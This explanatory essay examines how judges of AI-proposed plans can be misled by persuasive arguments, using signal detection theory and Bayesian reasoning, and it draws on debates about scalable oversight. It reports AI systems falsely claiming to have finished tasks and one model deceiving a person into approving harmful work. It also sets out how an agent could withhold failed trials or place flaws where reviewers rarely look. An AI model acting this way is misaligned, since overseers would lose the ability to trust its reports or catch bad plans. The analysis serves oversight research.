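# Persuasive arguments for bad proposals, and judging AI-generated plans by their supporting reasoning

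## What it means to judge a plan by the argument for it

AI systems increasingly propose things for someone else to approve, such as a change to a program or a design for an experiment, and they usually give reasons for the proposal. The judge is whoever has to approve it, either a person or another AI model. Judges often cannot try the plan first and lack the time or knowledge to evaluate it independently, so they have to rely on the supporting argument. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods by which weaker judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and much of their work concerns how far a judge can rely on such arguments.

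Suppose an AI company runs a three-week safety test on every new model before release. The model works through long simulated jobs that give it chances to cheat or hide what it is doing, and staff read the records. An AI research agent, a system that plans and carries out research with little supervision, proposes replacing this with a cheaper test, in which the new model answers a set of short questions and another model marks the answers in an afternoon. In ten well-written pages, the agent reports that the two tests agreed on all twelve models that have taken both, calculates the savings, and answers the objections a careful reader would raise. The company's head of safety has to accept or reject the plan.

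Most of this is realistic. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, described agents that search the literature, propose a method for correcting a fault in a model, train the model for about half an hour and test the result, over many rounds. The method is tested against a fixed benchmark, which is one reason Anthropic thinks the work is comparatively safe to automate. There is no such benchmark for judging a proposal to change the test itself. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect agents to devise their own measures of safety as automation goes on, and think those measures are more likely than human ones to contain flaws that are hard to spot. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can safely test an advanced model by putting it where it could do serious harm. Every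 safety test is therefore an indirect measure of how the model would behave there, and someone has to judge how good a measure it is.

Specialists find this sort of judgement hard. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals written by an AI model. After a round of discussion, Baig et al. kept only the confident, clear-cut preferences, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. The best AI model agreed with it 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark treats the researchers' preferences as the right answers, so the 77% measures agreement between judges, and the preferred proposal in a pair may not be the one that would have worked.

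### The plan, the argument and the reader

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the proposed test is a good replacement for the slow one, whether the ten pages of argument support that conclusion, and whether they convince the head of safety. An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. It is persuasive if it makes a judge more likely to accept the conclusion, whether or not it is sound.

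The two tests agreed on twelve models. If none of those models was hiding anything, both tests would have passed them all, and the agreement is no evidence of how the cheaper test would treat a model that does hide something. The argument would then be unsound even though every figure in it is true. A reader could easily miss this, because checking the ten pages sentence by sentence turns up no error. The cheaper test might still be excellent, since the agent may have found a very good set of questions and defended it badly. Refuting the argument removes a reason to adopt the test but doesn't show that the test fails.

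A sound argument can also recommend a bad plan. *On the prospect of an experimental account of argumentation* draws the standard distinction between deductive arguments, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, and inductive arguments, in which they support it more or less strongly. Arguments for plans are nearly always inductive because they concern what will happen. Suppose the company had deliberately trained six of the twelve models to deceive, and both tests caught all six. That would be real support for the cheaper test, but the next model might still deceive in a way that only the long simulated jobs reveal. Whether the argument convinces the head of safety is a separate question. The same evidence, presented as a page of dense statistics, might fail to persuade someone whom the fluent but faulty version would have convinced.

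It is hard to define what counts as real support for a claim. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, point out that classical logic is too strict, because most everyday arguments are not logically valid, and also too lax, because it allows worthless inferences such as "A, therefore B or not B", where A is irrelevant. Mapping which statements someone offers as support and which as rebuttal is not enough either, because people can offer an objection that gives no reason to doubt the claim. For example, someone could deny that a book is in the library on the ground that the moon is made of cheese. A useful measure has to depend on the content of the argument, so they use probability.

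### What an argument is worth as evidence

Before reading the ten pages, the head of safety has some idea of how often proposals like this one turn out well. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the revision:

odds that the plan is good, after the argument = odds before × P(A | good) / P(A | bad)

Here A is the arrival of an argument like this one. P(A | good) is the probability that a good plan would come with such an argument, and P(A | bad) is the probability that a bad plan would. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which Assaad and colleagues use to measure the strength of an argument.

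Suppose one plan in five is good, so the odds start at 1 to 4. If 90% of good plans and only 30% of bad plans come with ten convincing pages, the ratio of the two percentages is 3. The odds rise to 3 to 4, and the probability that the plan is good rises from 20% to about 43%. If the agent can write ten convincing pages for any plan, the two percentages are equal, the ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 20%, however good the pages are. The ratio would fall below 1 if good plans tended to come with a quick demonstration and only doubtful ones needed ten pages of advocacy.

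The worth of an argument depends partly on facts outside it. The same ten pages are stronger evidence when they come from an engineer whose past proposals worked out than when they come from a system that writes equally well for either side. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* sets out the Bayesian view that who gives an argument is often evidence in its own right, whereas older teaching on argument treated attention to the source as a fallacy.

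The ratio also depends on how much of the argument the judge can take in. A judge who notices only that the argument is well written has to use the ratio for well-written arguments, which may be close to 1. A judge who can find out whether any of the twelve models was deceptive has more specific evidence, and bad plans offer a well-supported answer to that question much less often than they offer good prose. Most of the dispute over AI-written arguments is about which of these two positions human judges are in.

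### Two mistakes and two measures

A judge can err by accepting a bad plan (a false acceptance) or rejecting a good one (a false rejection). In the safety test, a false rejection wastes three weeks of staff time on each model, but a false acceptance is much worse because it may let a dangerous model through. Bowkis and colleagues stress that the usual remedy, noticing the error later and correcting it, may come too late once the model is in use.

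Counting one kind of mistake reveals little about a judge, since any judge can avoid accepting bad plans by rejecting every plan. Psychologists met the same difficulty when they asked people whether they had heard a faint tone, because some listeners say yes more readily than others with equally good hearing. They solved it with signal detection theory, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a standard account. When the theory is applied to plans, each plan leaves the judge with an impression of some strength, and the judge accepts the plan if that impression passes a threshold. Good plans leave stronger impressions than bad ones on average, but the two groups overlap. Two numbers describe the judge: how far apart the groups are, and where the threshold is.

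Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, write them in a form that suits the approval of plans:

d′ = z(correct rejection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = ½ × [z(correct rejection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The correct rejection rate is the share of bad plans that the judge rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of good plans it rejects. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first number, d′ (read "d-prime"), measures discrimination. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell good plans from bad, and higher is better. The second, c, is the acceptance threshold. A c of 0 means the judge leans neither way, and a negative c means it is readier to accept. The meaning of the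 sign can differ between studies. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts rejecting flawed work as the "hit", so a negative c there means a readiness to reject.

Suppose a judge reviews 100 plans, 20 of which are good. Without supporting arguments, the judge accepts 80% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones. When each plan comes with a persuasive argument, those rates rise to about 91% and 50%.

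| | Without arguments | With arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted (of 20) | 16 | about 18 |
| Bad plans accepted (of 80) | 24 | 40 |
| Share of accepted plans that are good | 40% | about 31% |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 72 | about 58 |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| c | −0.16 | −0.68 |

In the first column the judge rejects 70% of the bad plans and 20% of the good ones, so d′ is 0.52 − (−0.84), or about 1.37. In the second the rejection rates are 50% and roughly 9%, and d′ is 0 − (−1.37), the same figure. The judge distinguishes good plans from bad ones as well as before, but accepts more of both. Because bad plans are four times as common, most of the additional plans it accepts are bad, with sixteen more bad plans and about two more good ones.

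The arguments also make the judge's approval weaker evidence for anyone who sees only the verdict, such as a manager. Without the arguments, the judge approves good plans about 2.7 times as often as bad ones (80/30). With them, this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.8 (91/50).

Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide here. It falls from 72 to 58 in the table, but if the same judge saw 100 plans of which 80 were good, and accepted good and bad plans at the same rates as in the table, accuracy would rise from 78 to 83, because leniency produces more correct verdicts when most plans are good. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that a single accuracy score cannot show whether a judge has become better at telling good from bad or has only shifted the threshold for acceptance. In experiments, Cai and colleagues found a shift towards acceptance, while Chen and colleagues found one towards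 rejection.

The remedy depends on which problem the judge has. A judge whose threshold has slipped can be stricter, which in the example would fully restore the first column. A judge with poor discrimination would only make a different mix of mistakes by being stricter, and needs better evidence or more skill. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of jury instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt, which change how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. They also note that d′ is independent of the threshold only if the impressions from good and bad cases both follow bell curves of equal width, and they consider the equal widths particularly doubtful. If either assumption fails, a change in d′ may come from a moved threshold.

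How strict the judge should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If wrongly adopting the cheaper test would do ten times the harm of wrongly keeping the slow one, the head of safety should accept the plan only when the odds in its favour are better than 10 to 1. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, that takes evidence with a likelihood ratio above 40. Ten well-written pages are unlikely to provide evidence that strong unless the head of safety can check their claims.

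### How the question arose for AI

The problem has had a name in AI safety for about a decade. In *Safe plan identification and verification* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, considered an AI that carries out limited tasks on people's orders. He asked how its users could convey a task so that the AI can recognise outcomes in which it has done the task, and can find a plan that reaches one of them without bad side effects. He separately required that the user be able to verify that the plan is acceptable "via some series of further questions". This matters because an AI could find a safe plan without its user having any way to know that it is safe.

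It also asks for more than ten pages. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models*, separate three things that people call an argument: a single reason, a set of premises with a conclusion, and an exchange between parties. The agent has handed over premises and a conclusion. Yudkowsky's user takes part in an exchange and can ask which twelve models they were. (A later proposal, debate, gives the job of raising such points to a rival AI.)

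Questions help only if the answers are honest attempts to inform. *Task-directed AGI*, a companion page on Arbital, a wiki where Yudkowsky wrote about AI, lists as an open problem how an AI could explain things to its programmers without searching for whatever explanation scores best with them. In the discussion below the page, Yudkowsky raised a more severe version of this problem with Paul Christiano, a researcher who favoured building AI around the actions that people would approve. Yudkowsky argued that a powerful search for proposals that people will approve may find one that they approve by mistake and that kills them. Christiano thought that an AI able to predict people reasonably well would avoid anything so plainly unwanted. He allowed that something might go wrong if the AI optimised its plans to escape objection, but said that this should never happen.

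The usual way of training AI systems relies on a judge's approval from the start. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training from human feedback as a three-part system. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the AI so that its answers score higher with the reward model, while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. In training from AI feedback, a model does some or all of the comparing. In Constitutional AI, as *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024) describes it, a model judges answers for harmlessness against a list of written principles, while people still compare answers for helpfulness.

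Irving and Askell (2019) wrote in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that an advanced AI trained in this way might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best. It could then give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to see. They distinguished this from intentional deception. The agent that proposed the cheaper test was not necessarily hiding anything when it left out that none of the twelve models was deceptive.

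## How a bad plan comes to have a convincing argument

An omission like that can happen in several ways. The agent may have reported only the evidence that favoured its plan, or drafted many plans and submitted the one that looked best. Its training may have removed the faults that reviewers notice and left the ones they miss. The agent may also have wanted the company to adopt a bad test. Only the last of these counts as intent to mislead. The others can apply to an agent doing its honest best, and to a human researcher.

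### Choosing which evidence to show

Suppose the agent tries the cheaper test on models with a known fault. A good version of the test finds the fault in 80% of trials, and a bad version finds it in 50%. The agent reports five trials in which the test found the fault.

If the agent ran only those five trials, each success is 1.6 times as likely with the good version as with the bad one (80/50), so the five together favour the good version by 1.6⁵, or about 10.5 to 1. With starting odds of 1 to 4, the probability that the test is good rises from 20% to about 72%. The same holds if someone drew the five at random from a longer list. But suppose the agent ran twenty trials and picked five successes to report. The report would contain the same sentences, and all of them would still be true. However, a good version nearly always succeeds at least five times in twenty, and a bad version does so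 more than 99% of the time. The ratio is then about 1 to 1, and the probability stays at 20%.

*Filtered evidence*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines the term as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky described an extreme case in *The Bottom Line* (2007). One of two boxes contains a diamond, and a "clever arguer" offers to speak for whichever box's owner pays more. The arguer writes the conclusion at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours that owner's box, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. Nothing written above the conclusion can change how often it is right, because the arguer would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were. A curious inquirer, who lists all the signs before working out a conclusion, may produce a similar page, but other signs would have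 led the inquirer to another conclusion.

In a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky argued that listeners should ask what rule the speaker used to choose what to report. For example, someone flips a coin that is biased two to one towards either heads or tails. After ten flips, the speaker reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips beforehand, the report favours the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1. If the speaker always names three heads when there are at least three, the report favours the heads-biased coin by only about 1.4 to 1. If the speaker always names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the report favours the tails-biased coin by 16 to 1.

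Yudkowsky also warned against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who already knows the best evidence on both sides has no reason to suspect that more is missing, and the blue stamp still counts as evidence. Filtered arguments are most dangerous to someone hearing about a question for the first time and from only one side, which is roughly the head of safety's position.

In a comment below the post, Yudkowsky reasoned that a listener's confidence should rise with each point a clever arguer makes, because an arguer for an empty box would probably have fewer points to make. It should then drop sharply when the arguer reaches "therefore", since no more points are coming. This works only if arguers run out of points sooner for bad cases than for good ones. A listener couldn't judge an AI's plan this way if the AI could find a hundred true points in favour of any plan.

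Economics has a more hopeful result. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has a fixed number of facts about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misstate them. The buyer knows how many facts there are. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the buyer assumes the worst about any missing fact, and the salesman hides nothing that matters to the buyer. The salesman could always show everything, so he would withhold a fact only if doing so left the buyer at least as optimistic as the whole truth would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's habits is not too optimistic on average, so the salesman never gains by withholding.

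If a head of safety knows that there were twenty trials and that the agent could have shown them all, but the agent reports only five successes, the head of safety should assume that the other fifteen trials failed. Five successes and fifteen failures favour the bad version by about 89,000 to 1. An agent with sixteen successes would show all sixteen, and even if the head of safety assumes that the other four trials failed, that record favours the good version by about 47 to 1.

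Milgrom found that when the buyer has time for only a few facts, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better. If the head of safety will read just five trials, any version of the test can supply five successes, and the ratio returns to about 1 to 1. Reading more trials helps a great deal, because if an agent can produce fifteen successes out of twenty, the evidence favours the good version by about 39 to 1.

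The buyer must also be able to detect withholding, which Milgrom notes amounts to verifying a statement like "I have reported everything I know." *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose own tests are sometimes inconclusive, and who can therefore pass off some bad results as missing ones. Even slight doubt about whether results were withheld can weaken the evidence considerably. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the agent ran twenty trials and picked five successes to report, and otherwise it ran only five. Five reported successes then favour the good version by about 3 to 1, compared with 10.5 to 1 if the agent had certainly run only five trials.

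People also tend to be less sceptical than Milgrom's buyer. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting about what the senders had left out. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and those who expected more trust withheld more.

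Unlike an ordinary buyer, an AI company can record every trial its agent runs and so knows how many there were. The record is less useful for choices the agent makes before any trial. Bowkis and colleagues point out that automated safety testing involves many such choices, including which behaviours to look for and what kind of situation to put the model in. An agent can also filter evidence without meaning to. It may try several versions of an analysis, blame the failures on mistakes in its own set-up, and report the version that worked.

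### Picking the best-looking of many plans

An agent can also select among whole plans. It might draft a thousand safety tests, estimate how good each would look to the head of safety, and submit the one with the highest estimate. Even if every draft includes all the relevant evidence, the chosen one will usually look better than it is.

A simple model shows by how much. Each plan's appearance is its true value plus an error:

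appearance = true value + error

Assume that true values and errors both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. Place the average candidate at 0 on both scales, measure everything in standard deviations of true value, and let the errors spread s times as widely as the true values. Appearances then have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). The best of n candidates looks about m√(1 + s²) better than average, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. For a thousand candidates m is about 3.24. On average, a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of that appearance is true value, which gives:

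expected true value of the best-looking plan = m / √(1 + s²)

| Candidates | True value (equal spreads) | Error (equal spreads) | True value (error spread three times as large) | Error (error spread three times as large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 13.8 |

With a thousand candidates, if errors in judging quality spread as widely as quality itself, the winner is about 2.3 standard deviations better than average but looks twice that far above it. If the errors spread three times as widely as quality, the winner looks more than 10 standard deviations better than average but is only about 1.0 better, and in roughly one case in seven it is worse than the average candidate.

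In this model, picking the best-looking plan still helps on average, and searching through more plans helps more. Whether it helps enough depends on how good a plan has to be. If a plan must be at least two standard deviations above average to be worth adopting, the best-looking of a thousand qualifies about 65% of the time with equal spreads and about 15% of the time with the wider errors. In both cases, the winner looks more impressive as the search gets larger.

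Bidders at auctions have the same problem. Milgrom explains later in the same paper that a bidder for oil rights is more likely to win after overestimating the oil than after underestimating it, so winners who trust their own estimates tend to pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse. Bidders can still make a profit if they lower their bids to allow for it. Similarly, a judge of plans can halve a plan's apparent advantage over the average when errors in judgement vary as widely as the plans' true quality, or divide it by ten when errors vary three times as widely. But the judge has to know how large these errors usually are.

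The allowance also depends on the bell curves. Very large errors are extremely rare on a bell curve, where fewer than one in a hundred errors above four standard deviations also exceed five. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a plan that is good and somewhat overrated. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. For example, if the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x³, about half of the errors above 4 also exceed 5. A very high score then most likely comes from an ordinary plan with one enormous error.

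Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what this does to a judge who accepts only plans that score above a threshold t. Write V for true value, X for error and E for the average. If V and X are independent, and X has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than V's, then:

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

As the judge's standard rises without limit, the average quality of the accepted plans falls back to the average for all the candidates. If instead the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted plans grows without limit. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that the accepted plans are, on average, no better or worse than a random draw.

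It is unclear how often errors are heavy-tailed in practice. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. The researchers warn that future sources of reward may differ. A score with a fixed maximum cannot have a heavy tail, but the judge cannot use it to choose among plans that reach the maximum.

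They also concede that true value and error are probably not independent, which may be a more serious problem. For example, making a safety test too easy makes it a worse test, but also makes it more appealing because it gives cleaner results and costs less to run. Suppose errors have three times the standard deviation of true values and a correlation of −0.5 with them. The best-looking of a thousand plans then has a true value about 0.6 standard deviations below the average candidate's, on average, and searching through more plans lowers it further. This result doesn't depend on the separate argument that bad plans outnumber good ones.

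### Training on a judge's approval

A company that picks the best of a thousand drafts has to repeat the search for every new plan. Training an agent on reviewers' approval changes the agent, so its first draft is already the kind of plan reviewers like. Reviewers give low scores to plans with errors they catch, so training makes similar plans rarer, but it does not discourage the errors they miss.

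Suppose that before this training, 40 of every 100 plans an agent writes contain an obvious error, another 10 contain a subtle one, and the rest are good. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and approve every plan in which they find no error. Training then cuts the share of plans with an obvious error to 2 in 100.

| | Before training | After obvious errors fall | If subtle errors also rise |
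|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with an obvious error (of 100) | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Plans with a subtle error (of 100) | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Share of bad plans that reviewers catch | 74% | 23% | 15% |
| Share of approved plans that are bad | 21% | 9% | 29% |

In the middle column, the agent makes far fewer errors after training, and a smaller share of the approved plans are bad. But reviewers who once caught three-quarters of the bad plans now catch fewer than a quarter, although their skill has not changed. A company that measured its reviewers on the untrained agent's work would badly overestimate how much protection they give.

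The last column shows what happens if subtle errors make reviewers more likely to approve a plan. A plan that overstates its evidence can look stronger than an honest version, and reviewers who compare the two will then prefer it. Training makes overstatement more common, and the approved plans end up worse than before training. Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in AI-generated research to be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and think continued training could make them harder to spot. Experiments are needed to measure how strong the effect is in practice.

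Some errors escape notice because no human researcher would make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden aims and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Renaming the file takes a moment, but a reviewer looking for the mistakes people make may never check the name.

The usual limit on how far training may move a model from its starting point does not always prevent such problems. Kwa and colleagues proved that, if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score by any amount while barely changing, by occasionally producing an output with an enormous score. An output that scores t and appears a fraction c/t of the time adds about c to the average. As t grows, these outputs become rarer and the measured drift shrinks towards zero. The model's other outputs stay the same, so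 its true quality does not improve. Kwa and colleagues show only that such solutions exist, and they think ordinary training is more likely to find others.

Training can also give everything an agent writes the same blind spot, so the agent could write an overconfident assessment in good faith. Suppose ten papers each provide 2-to-1 evidence that a new model is safe. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence is about 1,000 to 1, but if they all rest on the same piece of evidence, it is still 2 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues argue that papers from similar agents will share assumptions in ways that are hard to trace, so an overall assessment can be far too confident even when no single paper contains a mistake.

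### Intent to mislead

An agent that wants a bad plan to succeed can do all of this on purpose. It can leave out failed trials, search for the draft its judge will like best, and put the flaw where the judge rarely looks. Unlike Milgrom's salesman, it can also lie, so if asked whether any of the twelve models was deceptive, it may invent an answer.

Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. They set it aside for most of their paper to show that misleading safety assessments can arise without it. It can be hard to tell in practice whether a model is scheming. They cite OpenAI's figure that its model GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. The model may well have had information showing that these reports were false, but training that rewards the appearance of finished work could produce the same behaviour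 in a model with no hidden objective.

Evidence of deliberate deception in recent models is mixed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed instances of four advanced models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants. In July 2026, however, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real person outside the test into approving harmful work. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

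Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model frequently decided that the people it was dealing with were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It often went ahead even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The Indian Express reports, in *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, that AISI describes this as motivated reasoning and that the faulty justifications never favoured the opposite conclusion. If the errors had been careless, some of them should have done so. The pattern is closer to Yudkowsky's clever arguer, who writes the conclusion first, but it does not establish that the model knew its reasons were bad.

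### A well-meaning adviser that is wrong

An AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone can still be very persuasive and mistaken. It may report all the evidence it has, answer every question honestly and hold the view it argues for.

In most subjects, events eventually expose mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Events would also expose a bad safety test, though perhaps only after a dangerous model had passed it. But no experiment would reveal a mistake in an AI's ethical argument, such as an argument that governments should give the suffering of animals the same weight as that of people, or that people alive today should make large sacrifices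 for those who will live thousands of years from now.

Training makes this harder to avoid. Developers could try to improve an AI's moral reasoning by having professional philosophers rate its arguments, but this rewards whatever the philosophers find convincing. Formal proof would settle some questions by showing that a conclusion follows from its premises, but moral disagreements are often about the premises. Developers could also penalise an AI for persuading people of claims that the developers can show to be false. These claims would have to come from subjects with known answers, and the AI's restraint might not carry over to ethics.

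Philosophers test a moral principle by asking whether it contradicts itself and whether it leads to conclusions that almost everyone finds unacceptable. The second test relies on people's moral reactions, which a persuasive enough AI could change. Someone who used to reject a conclusion might come to see that rejection as a prejudice. Moral progress has sometimes happened this way, so it would be hard to tell whether such a change was progress or a mistake, especially for people who had all heard the same arguments from the same system.

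The problem arises even if there are no moral facts, because people can still adopt a view that they would have rejected after longer reflection or with better information. Knowing that the AI was honest would not help much. People would have good reason to trust its motives, and might write its conclusions into laws and institutions that are difficult to reverse. They also could not check its record, as they could with an engineer, because nobody can count how many of its earlier moral conclusions were right.

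## The view that checking a plan is easier than devising it

Most plans companies want from AI are closer to engineering than to ethics, where nobody can score an AI's record. In engineering, people routinely judge work they could not have done themselves. Someone who could never design a phone can still tell a good one from a bad one. The researchers most hopeful about AI-written plans think much of science, including AI safety research, is like this too.

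In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, applied the idea to alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He argued that people could build an AI good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough in that one job, to help align its more capable successors, so they need not solve the problem once and for all. The AI would produce most of the ideas and people would evaluate them. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, have internet access, or tell people everything it knew.

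Leike asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, or the best of a million. In the model from the previous section, if a judge's errors vary three times as widely as the ideas' true quality, the best-looking of a million ideas is only about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. The proposal therefore depends on people being good at evaluation. Leike added that if they aren't, human researchers have a problem too, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else to use it. One commenter replied that people might be good at evaluating proposals from honest colleagues but bad at evaluating those from an AI that is trying to get the highest possible score.

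By the end of 2022 the plan was part of OpenAI's approach to alignment, and in July 2023 the company announced a team to carry it out. AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

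### Examples from research

Yudkowsky had argued that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, since in practice verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. (Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, think alignment is an exception.)

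Christiano gave several examples in reply to a reader. Confirming that general relativity explains existing observations is far easier for physicists than inventing the theory would have been. In theoretical computer science, a mediocre researcher can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, even in areas that nobody has formalised. Checking software is easier than writing it if the reviewer can use the program, get a clear explanation of what the programmer did and why, and see good tests. Confirming that someone has built a working quantum computer is much easier than building one, at least for someone who can run experiments on it. Christiano thought the same was true of philosophy and of ideas about alignment, particularly if the people proposing them have to justify them convincingly, but he admitted that the evidence there is less objective.

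Most of these checks involve more than reading an argument. The reviewer runs the program or does experiments on the machine, and Christiano noted that a machine learning paper is often not enough without the code or an independent replication. He was almost certain that people could also evaluate a chip from its design and manufacturing process, but said he had less first-hand experience of that. The chip example is the closest to the head of safety's task, which is to judge a test before relying on it.

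Another reader offered a counterexample. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. Nobody found a correct proof until 1976, so checking was much easier than proving, but a company that relied on Kempe's proof during those eleven years would have been relying on a mistake. Christiano claims that checking a plan is easier than devising it, but a judge also needs checking to be easy enough to catch mistakes before anyone acts on the plan.

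Readers also asked whether the claim holds when someone is trying to deceive the judge. Christiano thought that people who try their hardest to make hardware that others will consider useful usually end up making useful hardware. He thought it much harder to make useless hardware that passes for useful, and much easier to recognise a good argument that exposes it. His view is more plausible when the evaluation is thorough. A commenter on Leike's proposal thought that fooling people is obviously easier than honest work when they evaluate something briefly, but that honest work soon becomes easier when they take longer and hear from well-informed critics.

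Leike gave his fullest defence of the principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, in December 2022. His best evidence from science comes from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. By his estimate, a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. The committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and on 94% for accepting the top-rated papers.

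Such conferences usually accept roughly a quarter of papers, and two committees choosing that many at random would agree about 62% of the time, so 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks. At that acceptance rate, it means that a paper accepted by one committee has only a 54% chance of being accepted by the other. That is still about twice the rate expected by chance, for roughly one-eightieth of the effort. However, both committees might like the same attractive but mistaken paper, and Leike claimed only that reviewers can recognise work that is good enough for the conference. Some researchers have since run a more direct test by carrying out proposals after experts had rated them.

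Leike also listed exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements would need laboratory equipment to find out what is in them, so sellers can flood the market with products that lack the advertised benefits or even the advertised ingredients. Safety tests are similar, because a bad one can seem to work when nobody has an independent way to check its results.

### What an explanation adds

A judge who gets a plan without any reasons has to work out alone whether it will succeed, which may be as hard as devising it. A good explanation reduces the work. For example, someone looking for two factors of 8,051 by dividing it by each prime number in turn would succeed on the 23rd attempt, but someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. Most computer scientists believe that, for a large class of problems, solutions are quick to check but no method can always find them quickly.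 Leike took this as the formal version of his principle.

An argument for a plan can do something similar. The ten pages in favour of the cheaper safety test break one large question into smaller claims, for example that twelve models took both tests, that the results agreed, and that the savings are as large as the agent calculated. The head of safety can check each claim against the company's records or divide the claims among several people. The pages also show where to look. The case depends on the two tests agreeing, so the obvious next step is to find out what sort of models they agreed about. A reviewer needs to find only one serious flaw, while the agent had to get every important step right.

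Checking a plan's claims one by one works only if the claims together establish its conclusion. The agent's ten pages depend on an unwritten assumption that some of the twelve models had something to hide, so a reviewer who confirmed each claim would miss the flaw.

Leike also considered what to do when an AI can't explain its work. Suppose it writes a program that works only if a certain large number is prime. If it can explain a mathematical test for primes, people can follow the explanation and accept the result. If it has only a reliable hunch, Leike would throw the program away, whether the hunch is right or the AI is trying to sneak in a bug. The company would then have to use a slower program or leave the job to people. He thought this would be less of a problem for alignment research than for commercial products, because an AI that does alignment research doesn't have to compete in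 a market.

### Why a judge can afford to reject good plans

In the discussion of his 2022 proposal, Leike distinguished a strong and a weak version of the principle. The strong version is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones without help, or at least will not accept any bad ones. If that were true, ordinary training from human feedback would be enough to align the AI researcher. Leike thought it was unlikely, but he did not rule it out for the first AI systems that can do useful alignment research. He defended the weak version, which is that, given the same AI help, people are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

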